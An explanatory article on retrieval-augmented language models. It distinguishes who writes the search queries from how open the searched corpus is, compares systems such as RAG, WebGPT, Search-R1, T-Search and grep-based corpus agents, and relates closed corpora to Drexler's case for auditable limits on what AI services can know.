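# Query Autonomy and Corpus Openness in Retrieval Systems for Language Models

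## What is the difference between who writes the queries and what can be searched?

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. What the model can state from that training alone is its *parametric knowledge*, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge stops growing when training ends, and nobody can simply read it off the parameters. Engineers therefore often connect a model to a search system so that it can answer using retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many ideas in current systems come from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. The field had a standard reference work by 1983, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

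Anyone who builds a retrieval system makes two separate choices. The first is whether the model does the searching itself or a program does it by following steps fixed in advance. The second is whether the search covers the open web or a collection that the operator put together and can list. Discussions often conflate the two, as if a model that searches for itself must be searching the web. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a system could have read before it answered.

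### How a model answers from documents

A system's *corpus* is the collection of documents it can search. Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into passages and builds an index, a data structure for finding passages without reading them all. When a question comes in, something has to turn it into a *query*, the text that goes to the search system. A *retriever* scores the passages against the query and returns the best few, the "top-k results", where k is a number the designer picks. The program then places these passages in the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

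*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), the paper that gave the method its name, used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words. During training, the retriever returned five or ten of these passages for each question.

Keyword retrieval, one of the two main ways retrievers score passages, counts the words a passage shares with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for every query word that occurs in the passage. Rare words count more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long passages because they match more words by chance. A keyword search for "fragrance" will miss a passage that contains "perfume" but not "fragrance".

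Embedding retrieval tries to compare meanings, so "perfume" can match "fragrance". A neural network turns each question and passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar vectors for questions and the passages that answer them. In the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, the probability of picking passage z for question x is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)), where d(z) is the passage's vector, q(x) is the question's vector, and d(z)·q(x) is their inner product, which increases as the vectors point in more similar directions.

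When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, the share of exactly right answers on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, fell from 44.0 to 31.8 percent. On FEVER, a test of fact-checking, BM25 scored slightly higher (75.1 against 74.5 percent), perhaps because the claims contain many names, which keyword matching handles well. The choice of retriever can therefore affect accuracy a good deal, but it doesn't determine who writes the queries or what can be searched, since either kind of retriever can take queries from any source and index any text.

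### Two definitions

*Query autonomy* is the extent to which the model, rather than a fixed program, decides whether and when to search, what queries to use, and when to stop. In a *fixed pipeline*, at the low end, a program written in advance sets the steps and the queries. In *agentic search*, at the high end, the model issues queries in a loop and chooses each one based on earlier results.

*Corpus openness* is the degree to which the searchable material is outside the operator's control and cannot be listed in advance. In a *closed corpus*, such as a frozen download or a company's document store, the operator chooses which documents to include and can list them. The open web is at the most open end of this scale.

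Query autonomy depends on who decides what to search for, which is slightly different from who words the queries. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compares two systems that use the same retrieval backend and answer generator. The static system turns the question into several queries, sends them all, and passes the top 15 passages to the generator. This is a fixed pipeline even if a language model words the queries, because the results cannot change what the system searches for next. In the agentic system, the model calls the backend as a tool, receives five passages per call, and decides after each call whether to search again and for what. Query autonomy is low in the static system and high in the agentic one, although both search the same corpus.

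The corpus can also change while the querying stays the same. Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia, without changing the model or how it formed queries. They then asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the other year's index, accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 leaders. Both corpora were closed, so the test shows that the corpus can be changed separately, but seeing a move from a closed corpus to the web requires comparing different systems.

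### Four systems and one question

Two choices with two extremes each give four combinations, and researchers have built systems for all of them. The four can be compared on one question, "In what city and state was the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious born?" Answering it takes two facts, the singer's name (Britney Spears) and her birthplace (McComb, Mississippi). The question comes from a published run of the third system below, which records the queries that system wrote. The descriptions of the other three are inferred from their designs.

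The system of Lewis and colleagues has a **fixed pipeline and a closed corpus**. It turns the whole question into one vector and searches the 2018 Wikipedia passages once. The passage about the perfume names Spears but, in the text on record, doesn't include her birthplace. A passage from her biography gives the birthplace and mentions a perfume brand, but the printed part doesn't include the name Curious. A single search may retrieve both passages, which together give the model what it needs. If it retrieves only the first, the model has to supply the birthplace from parametric knowledge or get it wrong.

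**Fixed pipeline, open web.** Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, kept the simple rule for queries but searched the open web. Their program sent each question word for word to Google and fetched the top 20 pages. It split the pages into six-sentence paragraphs, ranked these by word matching, and gave the best 50, one at a time, to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. For the perfume question, the search could reach shop pages, fan sites or an interview from the same morning. Gopher had no part in the search, so it could not ask a second question after learning the singer's name.

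The results reflect that limitation. The 50 paragraphs contained the answer 85 percent of the time for Natural Questions, whose questions mostly take one step, but only 55.5 percent of the time for HotpotQA, whose questions chain facts together as the perfume question does. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that systems should learn to search, for instance by breaking a hard question into simpler ones. They also noted that search engines typically expand a query before running it, so Google may have searched for something slightly different even though it was sent each question word for word.

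In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own queries but searches a closed corpus. *Search-R1* trained small open models of the Qwen family by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a reward strengthens what worked. The only reward was for a correct final answer. Whenever the model writes a query between two special markers, the program pauses it, runs the search, pastes in the top three passages and lets the model continue.

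On the perfume question, the model first searched for "Curious fragrance information", which returned the passage naming Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace", which returned the passage naming McComb. Nobody could have programmed the second query in advance, because it contains a name that the first search had to find. The third query, "McComb, Mississippi location", returned nothing the answer still needed, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model checking itself. Their system allows four actions by default, so three searches and an answer would have used them all. A comparison model with similar training but no search mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

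All three queries went to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues both took their copy from the same earlier work on passage retrieval, so their systems could search practically the same material, though they are five years apart and search in very different ways.

**Model-written queries, open web.** In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. The model issues commands to search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage as a reference, or end the session. On the perfume question, it might begin much as Search-R1 did, but it could then follow links from a search result to pages that no query had returned. The main evaluation allowed up to 100 actions.

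The operator kept some control over what could be searched. Nakano and colleagues removed results and links from Reddit and Quora to keep the model from copying answers from those sites, and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question. This lowers corpus openness only a little, because an outsider can use the exclusions to identify some of the pages the system could not read, but still cannot list the pages it could.

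OpenAI's deep research, a commercial product from 2025, belongs in the same place. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin et al., 2025) describes systems of this type as running exhaustive searches across diverse sources and writing up the findings as a report.

| System | Who decides on the queries | Queries for the perfume question | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Fixed program | The question itself, once | Wikipedia, December 2018 |
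| Lazaridou and colleagues | Fixed program | The question itself, once | Web pages that Google returns |
| Jin and colleagues | Model | Three, each written after reading the last results | Wikipedia, 2018 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Model | As many as the model chooses, within the action limit | Web pages that Bing returns, and pages linked from them, minus the blocked ones |

### How current usage merges the two

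Recent writing mostly places these systems on a single scale from "static" retrieval to "agentic" search, but "static" has two meanings. When Lazaridou and colleagues wrote of "static snapshots" in 2022, they meant the corpus, a copy of Wikipedia that no longer changes. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) describes a move away from retrieval as a "static preprocessing step", meaning a search that happens once, before the model starts to reason. A reader who meets both uses can easily assume that a system that is no longer static in one sense is no longer static in the other.

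*SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), clearly describes high query autonomy. At each step t, the system draws an action from a policy, written π(a | M), where M is its working memory, which holds the question and everything the system has found and concluded so far. The action may be to retrieve with a new query, reason, use another tool or stop. The corpus appears in the formalism only as a hidden source that the model sees through its search results. The notation is the same whether or not the operator has a full list of what the corpus contains.

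The survey then classifies systems by planning, memory, tool orchestration and retrieval strategy, all of which concern control. An agent searching the live web and one searching a frozen copy of Wikipedia would get the same classification. Mishra and colleagues also describe WebGPT as a step from static pipelines toward agentic RAG. This is fair as a history of control, but they don't mention that WebGPT also moved beyond a closed corpus.

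Xi and colleagues trace a history from ordinary web search, through systems in which a model rewrites queries or summarises results, to autonomous search agents. Their definition of a search agent combines query autonomy with corpus openness, since the agent must both plan its own searches and retrieve "from diverse sources". They say these sources can include private databases, so the definition doesn't require web access. But a model that searches freely within one fixed collection meets only the first part of the definition.

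The survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrasts "closed-world" settings and static input with agents in open-ended, dynamic environments. Its closed worlds are benchmarks in mathematics and code, not document collections, and it lists search among the skills that agents use in stable environments. The contrast could still lead readers to think that autonomy and openness go together.

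This has led to at least one clear mislabelling. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes Search-R1 and another search agent, WebDancer, as systems that solve "web tasks" and need extra tools to turn the interactive web into static text. But Search-R1's published experiments did not use the web. The wording of the Search-R1 paper is partly to blame, since Jin and colleagues call their retriever a "search engine" and describe retrieval as "real-time", although the corpus was more than six years old when the paper came out.

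Some studies separate query autonomy from corpus openness. The Taiwanese comparison deliberately keeps the corpus fixed. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* uses the terms "static" and "dynamic", but its benchmark compares fixed and agentic retrieval on the same datasets with the same search budgets.

A single scale from static to agentic has no place for the second and third of the four systems, which are the informative ones. Suppose a company replaces a fixed pipeline over its own manuals with an agent that searches the web, and the answers improve. The improvement may have come from better queries or from better documents, and this comparison can't show which.

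The line also assigns risks to the wrong cause. Lazaridou and colleagues warned of misinformation, harmful content and results that nobody can reproduce because the search engine changes and new pages appear. The model in their system never wrote a query, so these risks came from the corpus. Nakano and colleagues worried that their training encouraged the model to pick references that human judges would find convincing, even if those references gave a one-sided view of the evidence. That could happen just as easily in a closed corpus that contains evidence on both sides.

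According to *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026), which designs knowledge bases for agents to explore, an agent with an ordinary search tool cannot easily tell whether the knowledge is missing or the query was badly written. If the corpus is closed, an outsider can find out by going through the documents. K. Eric Drexler's argument for building AI as bounded services gives a reason to want this kind of inspection. On the open web, an outsider cannot easily tell either, whoever wrote the query.

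## Why do service-based designs want a limit on what a system can know?

People can control what goes into a system even when they cannot see inside it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases part of his case for AI services on this fact. His argument is about advanced AI in general, so applying it to systems that search documents takes some extra steps.

### Services in place of one agent

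Drexler proposes *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), a model in which general ability belongs to a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including some that build new services. A typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Many earlier writers on AI risk had instead imagined a single agent that could improve itself and pursue open-ended goals in the world.

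Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation service takes in text, returns the translation, and is finished. It gains nothing from acquiring more computers or planning for next year, and developers who optimise it for both quality and efficiency will tend to remove any computation used for either. Drexler is far more worried about autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint.

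His formula covers results, resources and time, but not knowledge. In a separate section he argues that a narrow task can require very broad knowledge. A good translator needs to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives, but translation is still a bounded task. He therefore treats a limit on knowledge as one control among several, useful for some services and harmful to others.

Limiting what a system can know suits services with a narrow subject. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) mentions a system that designs hypersonic aircraft, which needs to understand structures, heat and aerodynamics, but not politics. If its developers leave out knowledge of politics, the system cannot make plans that depend on that knowledge, and they can know this without interpreting its parameters.

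### How control at the boundary works

In Section 9 of the 2019 report, Drexler grants that deep learning systems are opaque and may stay that way. Their developers may never learn how a network represents what it knows, but they can still know much about the scope of its knowledge because they choose its inputs. Information missing from those inputs "in both training and use" will also be missing from the system's algorithms, state and outputs.

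The boundary of this scope is fuzzy because a system can infer things that nobody told it. Drexler replies that inference has limits, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. In 2015 he made the same point about vocabulary. He argued that a system with no exposure to language could not infer a dictionary, and asked whether its guesses would produce Chinese, English or Klingon.

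Limiting the information a system has also limits what it can do, because it cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks. The limit still applies when several systems work together, because a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code the components use to communicate.

Drexler states this condition without symbols, but they make it easier to see. Let T be the information a component receives in training, U the information it receives in use, and Inf(T ∪ U) everything that could be worked out from the two together. Whatever the component knows or passes on lies within Inf(T ∪ U). If component A passes its output to component B, that output becomes part of B's U. An operator who wants to limit B must therefore limit the training of both, and one widely trained component can undo the limit for every component downstream of it.

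Memory needs its own control, or U will grow with every task. In a digital system, an operator can control memory by saving the system's state before a job and restoring it afterward, so that nothing from the job remains. Drexler calls this "checkpoint/restart", and he calls the control of information inputs "knowledge metering".

Two other ideas in Section 9 apply to search. If developers train a system with an efficient outside resource and make it hard for the system to duplicate that resource internally, it will tend to rely on the resource, and people can see when it does. A document collection could be that resource for factual knowledge. Drexler also suggests monitoring which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would be expected to look up food preparation, but a request about synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. Developers can monitor search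 queries in the same way by logging them.

The claim about absent information is close to true by definition. But a system can also infer things it wasn't given, and Drexler admitted in 2015 that, for informal knowledge of the world, how much it can infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". For example, a system that reasons well might infer a company's unannounced product from shipping records that don't mention it. Drexler also says that listing possible controls doesn't show that any of them is necessary or sufficient.

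### The condition that pretrained models fail

The phrase "in both training and use" is important, and in 2015 Drexler had a plan for meeting the training half of the requirement. Developers would first have an advanced AI system rewrite itself as the smallest program that could still learn in general. (The "MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length, the measure of size here.) Vocabulary and facts take up space and are easy to teach again later, so the rewriting would drop them. Developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject and keep track of what they put in. An auditor could check what each specialist knew at the start, because the developers had chosen all of it.

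Developers of language models instead train one model on an enormous range of text and then adapt it to many jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the 2019 report, explains the economics with invented figures. Suppose training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation of it costs only $1 billion. Nobody will then train the specialists separately. Most of the important AI systems will be modified versions of a few base models, and they may inherit the same flaws.

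Sharing a base model also matters for the boundary argument, although the essay is about costs and the pace of automation. A legal assistant and a cooking assistant built on the same base model were pretrained on the same text. In the notation above, T is now so large that a strict limit on U rules out very little. The comparison model that answered "Houston" to the perfume question had no documents to search, so its answer came from training, and a list of documents would not have shown where in the training text it originated.

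A closed corpus therefore cannot give a pretrained model the limit that Drexler described in 2019, because it limits what the model can look up but not its parametric knowledge. Both halves of Drexler's condition can still hold for private or very recent information, which is what matters most to many organisations. For example, a memo that a company wrote last week and never published is in no existing model's training data. If the memo is also missing from the corpus, and nothing else in the system's inputs reveals its contents, the system cannot report them except by a lucky guess.

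### Knowledge outside the model

Drexler's essay *Large Knowledge Models*, last updated in July 2025, starts from existing language models and proposes moving knowledge out of them. He calls their memories "faulty, opaque, and too-creative" and notes that nobody can attach source citations to a model's internal representations. He would instead store knowledge in separate data objects, each of which can carry its sources. People could add, remove or update these objects without retraining a model, and could trace a conclusion back to what supports it.

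This fits the 2019 argument in one important respect, because removing an entry from a store can make that information unavailable in use, which is far harder to do with a fact spread across a network's parameters. In a later overview of his essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects new methods to break the link between a model's size and the scope of its knowledge. If a capable model could keep most facts in an outside store, T would shrink, and meeting the training half of his condition would become feasible again.

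But he no longer seems to want a limit. He imagines knowledge models that have taken in all publicly available information. His example of good retrieval is OpenAI's Deep Research, which he credits with "credible research reports based on iterative reasoning and internet search". The boundary argument requires arguing from what information was missing, and nobody can do that with a product that searches the open web.

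The two positions are compatible, since Drexler had said in 2019 that some services need wide knowledge. In the earlier work he wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of powerful components, and in the essay he wants people to understand a fast-changing world well enough to make good decisions about it. For that purpose, knowing where a claim came from is more useful than knowing what the system could not have read. But a claim's source doesn't show which other documents the system could have used and didn't.

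His approval of Deep Research is also weak evidence that he favours the open web as such. He praises it in one sentence, on the grounds that retrieval reduces reliance on the model's memory, and a closed corpus can do that too. He doesn't discuss whether anyone could list or restore what the product searched.

Drexler wants to store knowledge as vectors because he thinks they can express more than text, but this would make the knowledge harder to inspect. An outsider can read documents directly, but would have to trust source labels or another model's translation to know what the vectors contain.

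### Five requirements an outsider can check

A closed corpus can offer something narrower than the 2019 limit but easier to test. An outsider should be able to establish which documents a system could have searched when it gave an answer, which of them it read, and what else might have contributed to the answer. The five requirements below define this in detail, and a system that meets them has an *auditable knowledge boundary*. Drexler uses neither the phrase nor the list. Both are a reconstruction of what his argument would imply for a system that searches.

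| Requirement | How an outsider could check it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can list the corpus | Ask for the list and look for a particular document | Nobody can show that a document was absent |
| The operator controls additions | Compare two dated lists and ask who approved each change | Someone can plant a document, or an automatic update can bring one in unnoticed |
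| The operator can restore past states | Ask for the corpus as it stood on the day of an answer | The audit covers a different collection from the one that the system searched |
| The system records what it read | Go through the record of a run | The outsider knows what was available but not what the system used |
| The operator excludes or declares all other sources | Check the system's network access and tools, and ask which model it runs on | Information from outside the list reaches the answer without anyone noticing |

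The requirements to list the corpus and control additions apply knowledge metering to documents. The ability to restore past states borrows from checkpoint/restart. Drexler wanted to reset the system so that it would not accumulate information, whereas an auditor wants to restore the corpus as it was. The record of what the system reads combines Drexler's idea of monitoring what a system accesses with the traceable sources of the 2025 essay.

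The last requirement is a compromise, because no pretrained model could meet Drexler's 2019 condition that other sources be absent. An operator can instead declare the model as a source, stating which model it is, when its training data ends, and whether answers may draw on its memory. The operator can then claim only that "this system could not have looked up X here". This is weaker than claiming "this system cannot know X", but an outsider can test it.

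None of the five requirements depends on who writes the queries. A system that searches the live web fails the first one even if a fixed program sends every query. Query autonomy mainly affects the record of reading. An auditor can read a fixed pipeline's code to see what the system will search for, but can know an agent's choices only if they are recorded.

### The objection that tasks do not split

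Drexler's model assumes that developers can divide large tasks into services with known jobs. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example is the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. Ngo cannot see how one service would understand the idea and another would write the essay, or how the first would pass the idea to the second.

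He allows that an AI system might consist of modules, but argues that it couldn't stay competitive if humans had to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate. Researchers had already found that systems that learned their own internal representations did better than systems with human-made ones. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, draws the same lesson from computer vision and language processing, but expects structured systems to arrive sooner because they need less computing power.

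The objection also applies to limits on information. If nobody can say in advance what a task will require, any limit may exclude information the task needs.

Drexler's answer in 2019 was that large organisations already divide both labour and knowledge. The people who run a chemical company's finances need little organic chemistry, and whoever coordinates them with the chemists needs only part of what each group knows. In the later overview, he adds that people have built spacecraft that reach the Moon although no single person understands everything involved. These are good examples of bounded tasks, but they don't show that bounded information works, because every specialist also brings a lifetime of general knowledge that nobody limited.

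He also points to a translation network whose parts developed different specialities during training. This example supports Ngo at least as much as Drexler, because nobody assigned those specialities, and Drexler himself expects such divisions of labour to have soft edges that follow efficiency and don't restrict what any part can do.

A better reply uses Drexler's own distinction between the scope of a task and the scope of knowledge. An operator can give the whole task to one model and limit the documents it can search. In the perfume question from Search-R1, nobody could have planned the second query in advance, yet every search stayed inside one fixed copy of Wikipedia. The model had learned to search without a human plan for the steps, but its queries and the passages it received were still ordinary text that anyone can read. At least for factual questions, then, a system can learn how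 to search and still have a readable interface.

An essay like Ngo's is a harder case because an operator could add Drexler's reports and notes from the conversations to a corpus, but would have to guess what else the writer might want partway through. Most of the background knowledge would come from the model's training, so the operator could state that the model has this knowledge but couldn't list everything it includes.

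## How much of the searching can a model take over?

A program can let a model choose only the wording of a query, or it can also let the model decide whether to search, what to look for next and when to stop. In the most autonomous designs, the model writes its own commands and runs them on the files. All of these designs can work on the same closed corpus, so an operator can choose among them without changing which documents the system can reach.

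### Fixed queries and sampled queries

Let x be the question. In a fixed pipeline the query is q = f(x), where f is a function that the designer chose in advance. The function may produce several queries, but it has to produce them all before the first result comes back. An agent instead draws its query at step t from a probability distribution:

q_t ~ π(· | x, q_1, r_1, …, q_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Here r_1 is what the first query returned, and π is the policy Mishra and colleagues describe, limited to search actions. The query depends on the question and on every earlier query and result. The "~" means the system samples the query, so two runs on the same question can produce different queries.

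The designs below fall between these two formulas or extend the second one.

| Design | What sets the query | Can earlier results change it? | What ends the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as written | A program copies the question | No | The program, after one search |
| One forced rewrite | The model, at a step the program imposes | No | The program, after one search |
| Choice whether to search | A program, from the question and the answer so far | Yes, through the answer so far | The model, when it finishes the answer |
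| New query after each reasoning step | The model's latest reasoning | Yes | The model, within a limit |
| Trained search policy | The model | Yes | The model, within a limit |
| Commands over the files | The model, which also picks the kind of operation | Yes | The model, within a limit |

### One forced rewrite

Searching with the question as written can miss relevant passages, because a question and the passage that answers it can look quite different. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduces HyDE, or "hypothetical document embeddings", in which a model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for real passages that resemble it.

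The program first gives the question to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, with an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". The model writes N paragraphs, d_1 to d_N, which may contain plenty of errors. An embedding network e turns each paragraph into a vector, and the program averages these with the vector of the question itself:

v = (e(d_1) + … + e(d_N) + e(x)) / (N + 1)

The retriever then returns the real passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with v. Gao and colleagues expect the embedding to lose most of the invented details, since a vector cannot hold everything in a paragraph.

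On a set of web-search questions from 2019, the method raised the ranking score from 44.5 to 61.3. (The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten.) The embedding network and the passages were the same, so the improvement came from the query. Its size also depended on which model wrote the paragraphs. Flan-T5, a smaller model, raised the score only to 48.9. With a retriever that had already been trained on this kind of question, Flan-T5's paragraphs lowered the score slightly, from 62.1 to 60.2, while InstructGPT's raised it to 67.4.

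HyDE's model doesn't control whether a search happens, and it writes its paragraphs before any results come back. Because those paragraphs are sampled at random, the same question can produce different queries on different runs. A system is agentic when its queries depend on earlier results, so sampling alone doesn't make it agentic.

A rewrite also brings the model's parametric knowledge into the search. On the perfume question, a model could include Britney Spears's name and birthplace in its imaginary paragraph, and one search might then find both of the passages it needed. If it wrote about Beyoncé instead, the paragraph would steer the search toward Houston, and there would be no second query to correct the mistake.

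### Choosing whether to search

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide before each sentence whether it needs documents. The model outputs a marker that means yes or no. If the marker is no, the model writes the sentence from memory. If it is yes, a retriever fetches passages using the question and the previous sentence of the answer, and the model writes a candidate sentence for each passage. The model then grades whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is useful. The program adds a weighted sum of these grades to the sentence's probability and keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

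Here the model controls when to search, but a fixed rule builds the query. Earlier results can still affect the query because they influenced the previous sentence. If the answer begins by naming Spears as the singer behind Curious, her name goes into the next search.

To teach the model when to search, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label thousands of examples, trained a second model to imitate the labels, and used that second model to insert the markers into the training text. After training, an operator can set a threshold, and the system searches whenever the probability of a yes exceeds it. The threshold can be low for fact-checking or high for a personal essay, without retraining the model.

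### New queries in the middle of reasoning

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) points out that to answer a question with several steps, a system must often retrieve something, reason about it, and retrieve again based on what it concluded. Its method, IRCoT, builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model writes a step of reasoning using the passages found so far, that step guides the next retrieval, and the model uses the new passages to write the next step. The model's reasoning determines what the system looks for, while the program runs the loop.

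*ReAct* (2022) makes searching an action that the model chooses. It also expands the set of actions an agent can take in its environment, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so the model can also act by writing a thought. A thought adds text to the context without retrieving anything, and the model uses that context to choose its next action.

Each step in ReAct consists of a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the action returned. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which describes the method as background, lists the actions as searching for an entity, looking up a string, and finishing with an answer. The finishing action lets the model decide when to stop. ReAct needs no special training, because the prompt includes a few human-written examples of thoughts and actions for the model to follow.

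### Training the search policy

Search-R1 gives the model much the same decisions as ReAct, so its query autonomy is no higher in that respect, but the model learns how to make them through reinforcement learning instead of from examples in a prompt. During training, the model makes several attempts at each question, and parameter updates make the choices in the better attempts more likely. Jin and colleagues report average relative gains of 41 and 20 percent for their two Search-R1 models over RAG systems with the same retriever and training data. *ReSearch* (2025) uses the same approach, and neither system gives the model examples of good reasoning to copy.

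Rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't reliably reward good searching, because the model may find all the right documents and still answer badly, or find none and answer correctly from memory. *T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model that only searches. The Russian company T-Tech released the model, also called T-Search, in October 2026. It returns a ranked list of up to ten passages with a short reason for each, and another model then writes the answer.

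Its reward is *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that a search returns. This is |F ∩ G| / |G|, where F is the set of passages in the final list and G is the set the question requires. In early experiments, Tsymboi and colleagues also tried rewards that penalised irrelevant passages, but the model learned to search less and return a short, incomplete list.

### A T-Search run, step by step

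T-Search works inside a harness, a program that passes the model's requests to the search system and enforces rules. The model has three tools. One searches the corpus, another saves passages and starts a new round, and the third submits the final ranking.

A run has at most five rounds, each with a budget of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first round, the model sends queries, reads the returned passages, and follows up on names it finds in them. When it has used 75 percent of the budget, the harness locks the search tool. The model must then either submit its ranking or start a new round.

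To start a new round, the model must have made at least five searches in the current one and save at least one passage, with a reason. It also lists which parts of the question it has covered and which remain open, summarises the round, and sets a goal for the next. The harness then starts the new round with only the original question, the saved passages and these notes, so old search results don't pile up in the model's input.

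Before the last round, the harness rejects a ranking if at least half of the listed parts are still open. In the last round, it accepts the model's best available ranking even if that many parts are open. If the model never submits a valid ranking, the harness builds one from the saved passages and fills any empty places with the highest-scoring passages from earlier searches.

Tsymboi and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of questions in English and Russian, each with a fixed corpus. A single run found 56.0 percent of the required evidence on average. The untrained base model found 41.5 percent with the same harness, tools and limits, so training improved the searching without giving the model any more decisions to make.

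Running the model three times on each question and merging the ranked lists raised average recall to 61.3 percent. Merging identical lists would not have helped, so the improvement also measures how much sampled searches differ. Agentic search does not require sampling, however. When Tsymboi and colleagues tested Search-R1 for comparison, they had it always pick the most probable next token, and the search was still agentic because its queries depended on earlier results.

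The model reaches documents only through the search tool, so an operator can replace the search backend without changing the model. With five backends searching the same fixed corpora, average recall ranged from 49.4 to 62.9 percent. Keyword search did best on three of the seven question sets and worst on three others.

The public demonstration also offers the live web as a menu option. The trained model, the tools and the rules about rounds stay the same, but each query now goes to a web-search service that returns five short extracts. This moves corpus openness from one end of the scale to the other without changing query autonomy. Tsymboi and colleagues give no recall figures for the web, where nobody has a full list of the relevant documents, so the demonstration shows that the switch is possible but not how well the model searches afterwards. They say the harness is meant to be restricted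 to an operator's own corpus.

### Commands over the files

In every design so far, the model can submit any query, but a retriever's scoring determines which few passages the model receives. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced *direct corpus interaction*, which gives the agent a command line and the raw files, with no index or embedding model.

The agent's main tool is grep, a standard program that prints every line of text matching a pattern. The agent can feed the output of one command into another, for example to keep only the lines that contain two rare words, and can open a file at the matching line. In one illustration, the agent searches a copy of Wikipedia for "Spider-Man" and keeps only lines that also contain "title". One result is the article "Spider-Man in film". The agent then searches for that exact phrase and finds a passage on James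 Cameron's screenplay.

This gives the model control that the definition of query autonomy only partly covers. Besides the search terms, the model chooses the operation, how strict the match must be, and how much surrounding text to read.

The main test used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an embedding retriever answered 69.0 percent of the questions correctly for $1,440. With direct access to the files, an agent using the same model answered 80.0 percent correctly for $1,016.

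Both agents wrote their own queries in a loop, so the 11 points measure the value of a different way of accessing the corpus, not what a model gains over a fixed pipeline. The two agents also ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues looked at the 176 questions that only the direct agent got right. The other agent's retriever had returned at least one of the documents with the evidence for 142 of them, and all of the documents for 59, so that agent mostly failed to use what it had found.

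A smaller experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, a cheap OpenAI model, had a similar result. On 100 questions, the direct agent found only 28 percent of the evidence documents on average, against 57 percent for the agent with the embedding retriever. Yet the direct agent answered 73 questions correctly, and the other agent answered 45. Searching one good document closely seems to have helped more than reading an extract from each of several.

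The direct agent's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of question. Li and colleagues also report large gains on multi-step questions about Wikipedia, but there they compared against systems running on other, mostly small, models. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 nano throughout. The direct agent again beat the one with an embedding retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, by 63.0 to 48.2 percent, but it trailed on each of four sets of multi-step Wikipedia questions, by 0.6 to 7.2 points.

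### What happens as the corpus grows

Without an index, a broad grep has to read every file each time, which also complicates any record of what the system has read. Li and colleagues tested the effect of collection size on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions by adding unrelated web pages. When the collection grew from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, the average number of tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9, time and cost more than doubled, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5 percent, and 20 of the 100 runs hit the limit on tool use.

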